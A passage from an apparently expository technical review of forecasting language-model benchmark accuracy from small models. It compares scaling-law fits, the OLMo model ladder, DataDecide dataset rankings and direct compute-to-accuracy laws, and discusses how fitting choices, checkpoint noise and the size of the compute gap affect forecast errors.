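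No model will reach a task loss of zero, because many correct answers can be worded in more than one way, and a model that reasons well will not be certain of an answer that the key wrongly marks as correct. Using the anchor point therefore means assuming that the S-curve seen in small models continues unchanged down to a loss no model can have. If scores level off at 70% for most of the losses that real models can reach, and would rise to 100% only at losses they cannot reach, the anchor point is still correct but the forecast is far too high.

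In a least-squares fit, one invented point can outweigh 1,400 real ones. At a loss of zero, curve A gives 97.2% and curve B gives 69.4%, so A misses the anchor by about 3 points and B by about 31. The anchor therefore adds roughly 0.09 more to the sum of squared errors for B than for A. If all 1,400 checkpoints had losses above 1.0, where the curves differ by no more than 0.1 points, the squared differences between the curves would add up to at most about 0.0014, and the anchor would count for more than 60 times as much as the data.

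That makes it a reasonable way to stabilize a noisy fit, but the resulting ceiling is an assumption. The forecaster could just as easily set b + a to a ceiling estimated from an audit and fit the other three constants.

### How far fitting choices move a result

After choosing the models and the formula, the forecaster still has to decide which data points to exclude, how to measure the fitting error, which algorithm to use to minimize it, and where to start that algorithm. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Of these, 45 reported a fitted law, but only 28 described how they had fitted it and only 19 provided their analysis code. Most did not meaningfully validate the law.

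The group then refitted scaling laws to three sets of models, changing one choice at a time, and every choice it tried affected the result. It judged many of the laws by the ratio of training tokens to parameters that they recommended for a large model:

- Removing the largest models caused a major shift in the recommended ratio.
- Using one fixed learning rate for every model, instead of tuning it for each, gave very different laws.
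- Including checkpoints from the middle of training sometimes made the fits more stable, but not reliably.
- Changing the measure of misfit mattered less than most other choices, though the recommendations still covered a wide range.
- With the formula that Kaplan's group had used, the fit kept recommending training on a single data point.

The starting point matters because the algorithms improve a guess in small steps and can stop at a solution that beats those nearby but is not the best overall. On the data recovered from Hoffmann's paper, a search from 4,500 starting points found the closest fit. Starting from Hoffmann's published constants gave nearly the same law as the published one, with a worse fit to the data. An analyst who starts from an earlier group's answer may therefore seem to confirm it.

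A thorough search does not remove the ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial data set and found two laws whose misfit was within 1% of the smallest possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest model in the data, the two laws differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei also searched four real series of models for laws that fitted at least as well as the one the standard method returns, and the most extreme of these differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard method's misfit was 2% to 180% above the minimum.

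These figures matter less for a benchmark forecast than they seem to, because loss changes so slowly with compute that two laws can differ by a factor of 75 in compute but only slightly in loss. Both papers also studied laws that predict loss from model size and data, so their numbers do not apply to the curve from loss to accuracy. That curve has the same kind of ambiguity, as curves A and B show, and it may well be worse there, because accuracy is noisier than loss and a small series of models often covers only the bottom of the S.

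### Checking a fit

The simplest check is to fit the curve without the largest models and see how well it predicts them. How far the held-out models lie beyond the fitted ones matters more than how many there are. In the example, a held-out model at a loss of 0.9 would not distinguish curves A and B, which differ there by only half a point, whereas one at 0.7 would. Accurate predictions a short distance ahead are therefore weak evidence of accuracy further out. If a forecaster tries several formulas and keeps whichever predicts the held-out models best, those models no longer provide an independent test, because they helped choose the curve.

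Fitting several formulas to the same data takes little effort and often shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of formula. If the sigmoid, the exponential and the line give similar forecasts, the choice between them does not matter at that distance from the data. If they give 58%, 64% and 46%, as they do at a loss of 0.7 in the table, the forecaster cannot yet predict accuracy to within a few points. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all three formulas could miss the same sudden rise or the same ceiling.

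The forecaster can test the ceiling by fixing it at 60%, 70% and so on up to 100%, refitting the other constants each time, and recording how much worse the fit gets. If the misfit barely changes between 70% and 100%, the data do not determine the ceiling within that range. Mlodozeniec and Frei automated a more rigorous version of this for scaling laws. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes, works out the smallest misfit that any law in each box could have, and discards the boxes where even that misfit is too large compared with the best law found so far. It can then find the highest and lowest forecasts among all the laws that fit nearly as well as the best one. For laws with three constants, this took under a minute for each end of the range, but for laws with five it took too much computation at the precision they wanted. The algorithm would need new bounds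 before it could handle a sigmoid.

Bootstrap intervals measure how much the forecast depends on which models happened to be in the data. The forecaster draws a new set of models at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, then refits the curve and makes a new forecast, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the forecasts. Where the data include checkpoints, the forecaster should draw whole training runs, since drawing single checkpoints treats near-copies as independent evidence and makes the interval too narrow. Technical faults can have the same effect. The optimiser fault that Besiroglu and colleagues found in Hoffmann's fit also made the published intervals implausibly tight.

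A bootstrap assumes that the formula and any anchor are correct. If every refit includes an invented point at 100%, nearly every refit will have a ceiling close to 100%, and the anchor will make the interval narrower than the data justify. Readers therefore need to compare the interval with forecasts from other formulas and other ceilings.

Lourie and colleagues recommend that every investigator also plot the data and check the residuals, the gaps between the scores and the curve. In the example, the scores are above the straight line at both ends and below it in the middle. With three models this pattern could be chance, but with thirty it would show that the relation is curved and that the line will probably underestimate the next model's score.

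When several curves pass these checks, the forecaster has to report a range. For the two sigmoids, the range is 53 to 58% at a loss of 0.7 and 62 to 76% at 0.5. Evidence from outside the fit can narrow the range. For example, if an audit finds that only 5% of the questions are faulty, those faults cannot explain a ceiling of 70%, and anyone who prefers curve B needs another reason to expect models to stop improving at 70%.

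## Testing the prediction on larger models

A curve that fits small models well can still be wrong for large ones, so the best test is to forecast a larger model's score and compare it with the actual score. In published tests, some forecasts were within a point or two and others missed by more than ten points. Sometimes one group accurately predicted a benchmark that another group predicted badly.

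### Early forecasts

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. A year later, Meta forecast Llama 3 405B's score on ARC-Challenge and reported that the forecast was slightly low. Bhagia and colleagues describe Meta's method as a two-step prediction through task loss. Meta included the older Llama 2 models in its second fit, so it extrapolated less far than the gap in compute suggests. Each developer chose which benchmark to report, so these two results do not show how often such forecasts fail.

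Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error rate on their 17 tests for three models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on a different corpus. The forecasts missed the actual error rate by 0.05% of its value for RedPajama, 0.14% for C4 and 2.94% for RefinedWeb, another collection of web text. Their forecast for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens missed by 3.6%. If the average error rate was around 50%, even that largest miss is less than two percentage points. The spread in the misses suggests that the 0.05% was partly luck.

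The same group's forecasts for single tests were much worse. On HellaSwag, the forecasts were off by 26% of the actual error rate for RedPajama, 80% for C4 and 82% for RefinedWeb. On LAMBADA, they were off by 14 to 17%.

The average was predictable only because the fit included a fairly large model. Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model raised the prediction error on the RedPajama average from 0.05% to 10.64%. Without that model, the target used about 240 times as much compute as the fitted models combined, up from about 20 times. The five remaining models still predicted the target's loss to within 0.7%.

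### The model ladder

Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict performance on each benchmark separately. Several of them work at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models they studied, so their work is also an example of a developer publishing such forecasts since 2024. The OLMo models are much smaller than those frontier developers sell.

The ladder has four model sizes, with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The group trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, which makes 16 models. The two main targets were OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens.

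The small models used the same data mixture as the target models and a matching schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. The 7-billion-parameter run stopped before its learning rate had fallen as far as planned, so the group trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate. The forecasts are for the end of the main pretraining stage, before the further training that OLMo 2 models received.

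The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 3.2% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter target, 1.3% of the compute for the other target, and less than 1% of the two combined. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model.

The group scored each question by taking the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. The table gives the errors in percentage points for three choices of loss, first for the 7-billion-parameter target and then for the 13-billion-parameter target.

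| Benchmark | Task loss | General loss on C4 | Loss over all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 2.6 | 9.0 / 10.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 4.7 | 5.9 / 8.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 2.5 / 2.4 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 / 1.6 | 3.7 / 4.7 | 0.5 / 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 / 3.5 | 4.2 / 5.2 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 / 3.8 | 1.0 / 5.1 | 3.5 / 0.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 / 9.9 | 1.0 / 1.7 | 4.5 / 5.4 |
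| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 / 11.1 | 0.9 / 2.5 | 13.1 / 12.3 |
| Average | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.0 / 3.5 | 5.1 / 5.3 |

Forecasts made with task loss, the main method, were within about two points for both targets on four benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the forecast for the smaller target was about 51%, but the model scored 62%. The test has few questions, but the resulting sampling error is only about 1.4 points, too small to explain the miss. Forecasts for ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions from the same source, were also 8 to 10 points too low, even though it has more questions than PIQA or Social IQa.

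Part of the ARC error came from the loss forecast. In the curve fitted to ARC-Challenge, the penalty for limited model size falls to about 0.01 bits per byte at 7 billion parameters, compared with about 0.21 in the MMLU curve. The ARC-Challenge fit therefore implied that larger models would gain almost nothing more from their size, but their actual loss was lower than it predicted. When the group replaced model size and data with total compute, which leaves three constants to fit instead of five, the error in the predicted loss fell by more than half on both ARC tests but rose on MMLU and HellaSwag. The five-constant formula had probably fitted noise in the ARC data.

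### Which loss gave the better forecasts

General loss on C4 gave a lower average error than task loss for both targets, but only because of the two ARC tests. Without them, task loss had an average error of 2.0 points for both targets, compared with 2.4 and 3.9 points for C4 loss. On MMLU, task loss was more accurate for both targets.

Bhagia and colleagues recommend task loss in general. They give most weight to MMLU and HellaSwag because these tests have far more questions than the others, and they expect C4 loss to work less well for tasks unlike ordinary web text. Test size is a good reason to discount OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, but a weak reason to discount ARC, where the misses were many times the sampling error. The comparison is also hard to use as a guide to choosing a loss, because the group made it after seeing the target models' scores. A forecaster who had picked one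 loss in advance could have predicted the ARC-Challenge score to within a point or missed it by ten, depending on the loss.

The group also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account, as Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested. This loss predicted accuracy slightly better than task loss did when the group used the targets' actual losses, but it barely changes as models improve. On PIQA, which has two options per question, it is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that scores 83%. A 0.6% error in the predicted loss therefore became a 2.9% error in the predicted accuracy. On MMLU, the forecasts missed by 9 and 10 points.

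### Larger targets and smaller ladders

The final version of the study also used the same 16 models to forecast the performance of a third OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens. The ladder used 0.45% as much compute as this target. Errors were higher overall, and again largest on noisy tests such as ARC. Bhagia and colleagues could still predict some tests to within three points, and give HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa as examples. Their examples do not include MMLU, which they had predicted best on the smaller targets. They conclude that the ladder can reliably estimate the performance of much larger models, which seems too strong because the predictions were good on some tests and poor on others.

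The group also tried reducing the ladder's compute. With the full ladder, the MMLU forecast for the 7-billion-parameter target was off by 1.3% of the score, but with a ladder that used only 0.1% of the target's compute, it was off by about 12%, or roughly six points. Adding larger models to the ladder reduced the error more than training the small ones for longer did.

The ladder is of little use when a model has to answer with an option's letter, because small models cannot yet do this. The two main targets learned this format during training. Their scores stayed at chance at first, rose quickly, and then improved slowly. The quick rise came at about the same step on every test, around step 70,000 for the smaller target and step 20,000 for the larger. Both steps correspond to roughly 1.2 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about six times the compute of the largest ladder model.

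The group therefore forecast MMLU scores in the letter format by fitting the curve to the target models' own checkpoints from the slow phase. The forecasts missed by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but getting the checkpoints required about half of the smaller model's training and a quarter of the larger one's. Each model also needed its own curve, because the two scored differently at the same task loss. Loss was a poor guide to the score here, as with fine-tuning, even though both models were trained on the same data mixture.

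### How many tasks scale predictably

In 2025, Lourie and colleagues re-examined the 46 tasks that Gadre's group had tested and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They plotted each task's score against validation loss and sorted the plots into six patterns. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly. The table describes each pattern and what a forecaster might do about it.

| Pattern | Score as loss falls | Possible response |
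|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises along a nearly straight line once the loss is transformed | Extrapolate the line |
| Noisy | Rises, but with a lot of scatter | Add questions or average more runs |
| Trendless | Shows no clear direction | Test models over a wider range of losses |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then rises steeply | Fit an S-curve once some models have begun to rise |
| Inverse | Falls | Find out why before extrapolating |
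| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction | Avoid forecasting from a simple curve |

The 39% is the share of tasks that showed predictable scaling, not the share of forecasts that succeeded. Lourie and colleagues did not hold out large models and try to predict their scores, and they give no numerical rule for assigning a task to a pattern. They also count an S-shaped curve as a departure from predictable scaling, whereas Bhagia's group used S-curves in all its forecasts that relied on task loss. Forecasts can still be poor for tasks that scale smoothly.

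The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Bhagia's group predicted scores on four of its eight tests to within about two points, but it had already excluded BoolQ and WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, as too noisy. Although the two figures measure different things, a success rate of about half on a selected set of tests is compatible with 39% on an unselected one.

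### The same task in different laboratories

For ten of the tasks, Lourie and colleagues could compare the results of Gadre's group with those of an independent project, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which had trained models on some of the same corpora but tested them with different software. The trends clearly differed on three of the ten tasks. Two were mentioned earlier: CommonsenseQA, where scores changed direction only in Gadre's results, and BoolQ, where a trend was visible only in Gadre's results. On the third, MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter were very different.

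The projects used different architectures, prompt wording and numbers of worked examples per prompt. Lourie and colleagues excluded another task, Social IQa, because the version in one software package had the wrong answers marked as correct. A mistake in the test software can therefore produce an odd scaling pattern.

Gadre's and Bhagia's groups also differed in which tests they found easy to predict. Gadre's group reported its misses as a percentage of the error rate. The table puts Bhagia's forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter target on the same scale.

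| Benchmark | Gadre and colleagues, three corpora | Bhagia and colleagues, task loss | Bhagia and colleagues, C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 26–82% | 6% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA | 2–17% | 10% | 2% |
| ARC-Easy | 5–29% | 54% | 7% |

HellaSwag was the hardest of these to predict for Gadre's group and the easiest for Bhagia's group with task loss. The reverse was true of ARC-Easy. Some of these percentages are large because strong models make few mistakes. For a model that gets 15% of questions wrong, an 8-point miss is 54% of the error rate. Even so, given the results in the table, it is hard to call a benchmark predictable or unpredictable without also saying which small models, loss and curve the forecaster used.

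### Possible explanations for irregular scaling

Some irregular patterns probably come from how researchers collected the data, as with the narrow range of losses that hid the trend in BoolQ. A narrow range can also make an irregular task look regular. If scores rise and then fall, a researcher whose models cover only the rise will see a clean trend. This could partly explain the difference on CommonsenseQA, although the number of answer choices also differed there.

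Some of the noise comes from small tests, where sampling error can hide a slow improvement. But sampling error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so it is a poor explanation for a score that keeps falling across many models.

Averaging over tasks works better as a remedy. Gadre's average over 17 tests was predictable to within 3%, even though the score on one of them, CommonsenseQA, changed direction in the same data. This supports Finnveden's hope that deviations on single benchmarks would average out. An average gives a general measure of progress, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about one particular ability.

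The choice of tasks also affects how predictable an average looks. Gadre's group left out tests with scores near chance, such as MMLU, but reports that including them does not invalidate its results. This offers limited reassurance, because a score that stays at chance is easy to predict until it starts to rise. Predictions of the average could be accurate over the tested range and then fail when scores on several hard tests begin to rise together.

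Lourie and colleagues say that their finding applies to current practice and that better methods of measuring and fitting may remove some of the difficulty. They compare this to early neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how to set them up.

### Predicting which dataset is better

A developer choosing between training datasets only needs to know which one will give the large model the higher score, not what that score will be. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether results from small models can predict this. They prepared 25 datasets by combining and filtering well-known collections of text. They then trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each dataset, with three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. The training budget was 100 tokens per parameter, but they stopped the runs for the second and third seeds early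 at every size except the largest.

The group measured decision accuracy, the share of all dataset pairs for which the small models' results correctly predicted the better dataset. The better dataset was the one whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score over the three seeds. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The simplest method was to train one small model on each dataset and assume that the datasets would rank the same at the larger size. With 150-million-parameter models, this ordered about 80% of dataset pairs correctly by average score on ten tests. Each of these models takes about 1/44 of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several small models, including a version of the ladder method, did no better for the same compute.

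Extrapolating can do worse than a simple ranking because every fitted curve has some error. Suppose models trained on two datasets will score 60% and 62%, and each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The forecaster will pick the wrong dataset about a third of the time. Comparing small models of one size avoids this fitting error, but it fails when the dataset that is worse for small models is better for large ones. The result covers only targets of 1 billion parameters, and such reversals could be more common over a wider gap in model size.

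A test can be good for ranking datasets even when its scores are hard to predict, and the reverse can also be true. ARC-Easy gave consistently good rankings with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target, but the ladder forecasts missed its score by 8 to 10 points. The ladder predicted HellaSwag's score well, but HellaSwag needed much more compute to give useful rankings. If every ARC-Easy forecast is 8 points too low, the ranking is still right, whereas a one-point error on HellaSwag can reverse the order of datasets that differ by only half a point.

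For small models, the probability given to the correct answer was at least as good as accuracy at predicting which dataset would give the larger model higher accuracy. Such measures predicted the better dataset in more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, with only 0.01% of the target model's compute. Models that small solve almost no programming problems, so their accuracy on those tests would be little use for comparing datasets.

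*DataDecide* also shows that a forecast can miss because of chance variation between training runs. For some datasets, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tests. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a forecaster who knows the average score exactly will still miss a single run's score by about 1.6 points on average. The ladder study had one run per target, so its misses of under a point on MMLU and PIQA may be partly luck, unless scores vary less for larger models or on larger tests.

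### Checkpoint noise as a warning sign

To identify unreliable forecasts before anyone trains the large model, Bhagia and colleagues proposed measuring how much the largest ladder model's results fluctuate near the end of training. They calculated the standard deviation of the task loss across its last ten checkpoints on each of ten tests, this time including BoolQ and WinoGrande. Tests with noisier losses tended to have larger errors in predicted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82.

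This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, it uses the error in forecasts that start from the target's true task loss. When forecasts start from model size and data instead, the correlation falls to about 0.32. Second, it depends heavily on WinoGrande, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Across the other nine tests, the correlation is only about 0.33, even when forecasts start from the true loss.

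Low noise in a test's loss is still a fairly good sign that the forecast will be accurate. The complete forecasts for the smaller target were within 2% of the actual score on the four tests with the least noise, which were HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and MMLU. High noise is a much less reliable guide, since errors on the six noisier tests ranged from 1.8% on BoolQ to 16.9% on ARC-Challenge. This makes sense, because noise can make a fitted curve inaccurate but doesn't always.

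When researchers rank datasets, noise matters only relative to the differences between the datasets' scores. Magnusson and colleagues found that their decisions were better on tests whose scores varied little between runs and widely across datasets. David Heineman and colleagues developed this into a general measure in *Signal and Noise* (2025). The signal is how widely a benchmark spreads the scores of different models, and the noise is how much one model's score fluctuates between checkpoints. They found that decisions based on small models were better on benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise, and that scaling-law forecasts had smaller errors on benchmarks with less noise.

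For example, suppose one dataset is better than another by 1 point and each model's score has a standard deviation of 1 point. A single pair of runs will rank the datasets correctly about 76% of the time. If the difference is 3 points and the standard deviation is 0.5, the ranking will almost always be correct.

### Deciding in advance whether to trust a forecast

The table compares the size of the error with the compute gap, which is the target model's compute divided by the total compute of all the small models in the fit.

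| Forecast | Gap in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues, average of 17 tests | 21 times | 0.05–2.9% of the error rate |
| Gadre and colleagues, without the largest small model | 240 times | 10.6% of the error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 31 times | 3.8 points on average, 0.6 on MMLU |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 75 times | 4.2 points on average, 0.3 on MMLU |
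| Bhagia and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 220 times | Within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7 billion parameters with a reduced ladder | 1,000 times | About 6 points on MMLU |

A forecaster can reasonably expect an error of about two points on a low-noise test when the gap is below about 75 times, if the small models already score above chance and share the target's training data and test format. Averages over many tests are also predictable at the shorter end of that range. Beyond about 200 times, errors of three points or more are likely even on favourable tests. OpenAI's forecast succeeded across a thousandfold gap, but it is a single case that covered only part of one benchmark.

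The forecaster can check several of these conditions on the small models alone. If dropping the largest of them changes the forecast by several points, as it did for Gadre's average, the forecast probably depends too much on that model to be reliable. Measuring checkpoint noise takes no extra training, and low noise is mildly reassuring.

A gap between the forecasts from task loss and general loss may be a better warning sign. For the 7-billion-parameter target, the two forecasts differed by about 10 points on ARC-Challenge and at least 7 on ARC-Easy, but by less than 2 on MMLU and PIQA. Bhagia and colleagues could have seen these gaps before testing the target, and the gaps would have picked out the two worst failures of their main method. They would not have shown which forecast was right, and this evidence comes from eight tests and one family of models.

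## Predicting scores without going through loss

A forecaster who knows the training compute and benchmark scores of earlier models can fit one curve from compute to score, without using loss. This direct prediction requires no validation text and one fit instead of two. Two groups that tried both methods on their own models reached opposite conclusions about whether it is also more accurate.

### A law from compute to accuracy

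Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. About three quarters of the training data was web text, and the rest was code and mathematics. For their main law they used only runs with 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted the formula from their ceiling experiment with the ceiling fixed at 100%:

−log Q = A/C^α

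The group first corrected multiple-choice scores for chance. It estimated the chance score by training ten tiny models and averaging their results, which gave 29% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge. Both differ from the 25% expected from guessing among four options, perhaps because a model that has learned almost nothing still picks some options more often because of their length or wording.

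The table applies the law to an invented four-option test on which each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q (α = 0.30).

| Compute | −log Q | Corrected score | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 2 | 13.5% | 35.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 36.8% | 52.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 70.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 83.4% |

The result is an S-curve that is much less flexible than the four-constant sigmoid. Its two constants only shift or stretch it along a logarithmic compute axis. Its ceiling is fixed, and on that axis it is always steepest at a corrected score of about 37%. Fitting the two constants to small models therefore determines the whole curve, which makes the extrapolation stable if the assumed shape is right.

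### How well the law extrapolated

The group fitted the law to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, leaving out any that scored less than 5 points above chance. The group then used it to predict the scores of about ten larger runs, with up to 6.7 times the compute. In the paper's benchmark-by-benchmark table, the average error over the twelve tests is 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible direct formula, a power law whose slope can change once, has six constants and an average error of 2.5 points. It did better than the simple law on six tests and worse on the other six.

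A separate table compares the simple law with two-step prediction and reports an average error of only 1.5 points for the simple law. For the two-step forecasts, the group predicted task loss from compute, then converted it to accuracy with a straight line or a logistic curve.

| Method | Average error on larger models (points) | Misfit on the fitted models (points) | R² on the fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
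| Direct, simple law | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.986 |
| Direct, six constants | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.993 |
| Two-step, straight line | 4.4 | 2.3 | 0.943 |
| Two-step, logistic curve | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.974 |

The paper describes these as averages over all benchmarks, but both direct figures match the averages for just five of the twelve: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The two-step figures presumably cover the same five. The simple law's average error was 2.4 points on the other seven and 2.0 over all twelve. The 2.0 is a fairer summary of its accuracy, but 1.5, its average over the five, is the right figure to compare with the two-step results.

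All four methods fitted the small models well, with an average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the curve accounts for) of at least 0.94. Krajewski and colleagues write that the two-step fits often looked better than the direct ones. On ARC-Challenge, the logistic two-step method did fit more closely than the six-constant formula, but it then extrapolated badly. On average, though, the two-step methods were worse at fitting the small models as well as at extrapolating.

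Direct prediction also worked for some quantities that have no obvious task loss. The group predicted the chance that a model solves a HumanEval programming problem at least once in k attempts, as a function of compute and k. The average error was 2.8 points on held-out combinations of the two. The error was 1.2 points for the average score over ten benchmarks.

### Whether the loss caused the larger errors

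Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding: an error in the predicted loss becomes a larger error in the predicted score. This can certainly happen, as it did with the ladder study's loss over all answer options. But a two-step forecast does not have to be worse than a direct one. Suppose the reducible loss follows its own power law in compute, L − E = B/C^β. Solving for C and substituting it into the direct law gives

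−log Q = A × ((L − E)/B)^(α/β)

Using this curve to translate loss into accuracy would give exactly the same forecast as the direct law. The two-step methods in the comparison used a straight line and a logistic curve instead, so the experiment tested the shape of the curve as well as the number of steps. The larger misfits on the small models suggest that the curve's shape, or the fitting procedure, accounts for some of the difference.

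The same paper has other evidence that loss was a good guide to scores. The group fitted logistic curves relating several kinds of loss to accuracy. With loss on C4 web text, the typical fitting error ranged from 0.2 points on HellaSwag to 1.6 on MMLU. A curve from loss to accuracy can therefore describe these models closely. But the group fitted the curves to scores it already had, so the results don't show that anyone could have found the right curve from small models alone.

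The group has released its losses and scores, so other researchers could repeat the two-step forecasts using the larger models' measured losses. This would separate the two sources of error without training any models.

It also found that the choice of loss made little difference, whereas in the ladder study it could change a forecast by ten points. When every run uses the same data, design and ratio of tokens to parameters, compute determines all the losses and they rise and fall together, so the choice among them matters less. For the same reason, loss adds little information about such runs once compute is known.

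### Why the ladder study reached the opposite conclusion

To test direct prediction, Bhagia and colleagues merged their two formulas into one, with seven constants, that predicts accuracy from model size and data. It did worse than their two-step method on four of eight tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. On CommonsenseQA the fit failed completely, and the predicted score did not depend on model size. They concluded that the single step was less robust.

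They also report an average error of more than 30 points for the single-step method, which is hard to reconcile with the per-test results. If that method did no worse than the two-step method on four of the eight tests, it must have missed the other four by about 56 points each. For the smaller target, that would mean predicting scores close to zero on all four, far below chance. The count of four tests out of eight is probably more reliable than that average.

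The two studies differed in several ways that affect direct prediction.

| | Krajewski and colleagues, main law | Bhagia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Constants in the direct formula | 2 | 7 |
| Runs in the direct fit | Up to about 40 | 16 |
| Tokens per parameter, fitted runs | 20 | 20 to 200 |
| Tokens per parameter, target models | 20 | About 570 and 380 |
| Target's compute relative to the largest fitted run | Up to 6.7 times | About 80 and 200 times |

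Seven constants are a lot to estimate from 16 runs. The ladder study's two-step method had much more data, about 1,400 checkpoints, for fitting the curve from loss to accuracy. A checkpoint from the middle of a run can lie on that curve even though its score differs from that of a finished model with the same size and data. This advantage of going through loss matters most to a developer who can afford only a few runs. The failure on CommonsenseQA is therefore better evidence against this formula than against direct prediction in general.

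The ratio of tokens to parameters matters because a law based on compute alone gives the same forecast for every model with the same compute. It would have missed the whole difference in MMLU score between Gopher and Chinchilla. Krajewski and colleagues dealt with this by replacing compute with model size and data:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

They fitted this version to runs with different ratios and tested it on the runs with the most compute and on those with 160 tokens per parameter. The average error was 1.8 points, so direct prediction can handle a varying ratio, at least up to 160. They did not compare this version with a two-step forecast. The ladder study's targets also had more than twice as many tokens per parameter as the runs tested here.

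The difference in forecasting distance is harder to resolve. A gap of less than sevenfold is short, so most reasonable curves should do fairly well over it. Krajewski's group also repeated its forecasts with different dividing lines between small and large models, and found the direct laws more reliable than the two-step ones over a wide range. However, it counted a forecast as successful if the error was below 10% of the score, which allows a miss of nearly six points on a score of 60%. The group also warns that fits can be brittle until the small models reach a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test.

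The evidence so far favours direct prediction for a short extrapolation within one recipe, when the developer already has dozens of finished runs. Neither study compares well-designed versions of both methods over a 100-fold gap. The choice of benchmarks may also make both methods look more accurate than they are, since most of the tasks Lourie and colleagues examined did not scale smoothly.

Loss is most useful when runs with the same compute turn out differently. A developer short of data may repeat the same documents many times, and each repetition uses as much compute as new text but usually teaches the model less. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* covered such runs. Its appendix reports that on every task, scores from runs of all sizes and training strategies fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss, so its averages do not hide tasks that depart from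 the pattern. A direct law would need one extra term for repetition and another for paraphrased text.

Both methods predict less reliably when the training mixture changes. When Krajewski's group trained a second series on C4 alone, the law again fitted well on eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. A direct curve fitted to the first series would have predicted steady improvement in code and mathematics.

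### Forecasts from public information

Outsiders can often estimate a closed model's training compute. In 2024 back-tests for Epoch AI, David Owen fitted curves from compute to benchmark scores across models from several developers, then checked how well the curves predicted the scores of models trained with more compute. The curves predicted aggregate scores better than scores on individual tasks.

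This method covers many models whose losses are secret, but it ignores differences in data, training methods and the ratio of tokens to parameters. Errors in the compute estimate also cause errors in the predicted score. In the invented example above, a forecaster who thinks a model used twice as much compute as it did will predict 58% for a model that scores 53%.

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues tried to allow for differences between developers in their 2024 work on observational scaling laws, so called because they use existing models instead of training new ones. They reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying measures of capability. Within a model family, such as Llama 2, they assumed that each measure S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

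S = θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between model families, so one developer can get more capability than another from the same compute. The same S-curve then converts every family's capability measures into a score on a new test. The forecast still has two steps, with benchmark scores taking the place of loss.

The method gives a forecaster many more models to use, including some far larger than most researchers could train. But the forecaster can't estimate its constants for a new family until the developer has released at least a couple of models from that family. Training on the benchmarks' format or on leaked questions can also inflate the capability measures. Bhagia and colleagues say that Sloth, a related method that also combines model families, gives less accurate predictions for a developer working on one family.

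A forecaster may care more about what score is achievable with a given amount of compute than about what a typical model will score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore studies the boundary of attainable performance instead of the average trend. Suppose 100 models used the same compute and averaged 50% on a test, but the best five scored above 68%. An average curve would pass through 50%, and a boundary drawn at the 95th percentile would pass through 68%.

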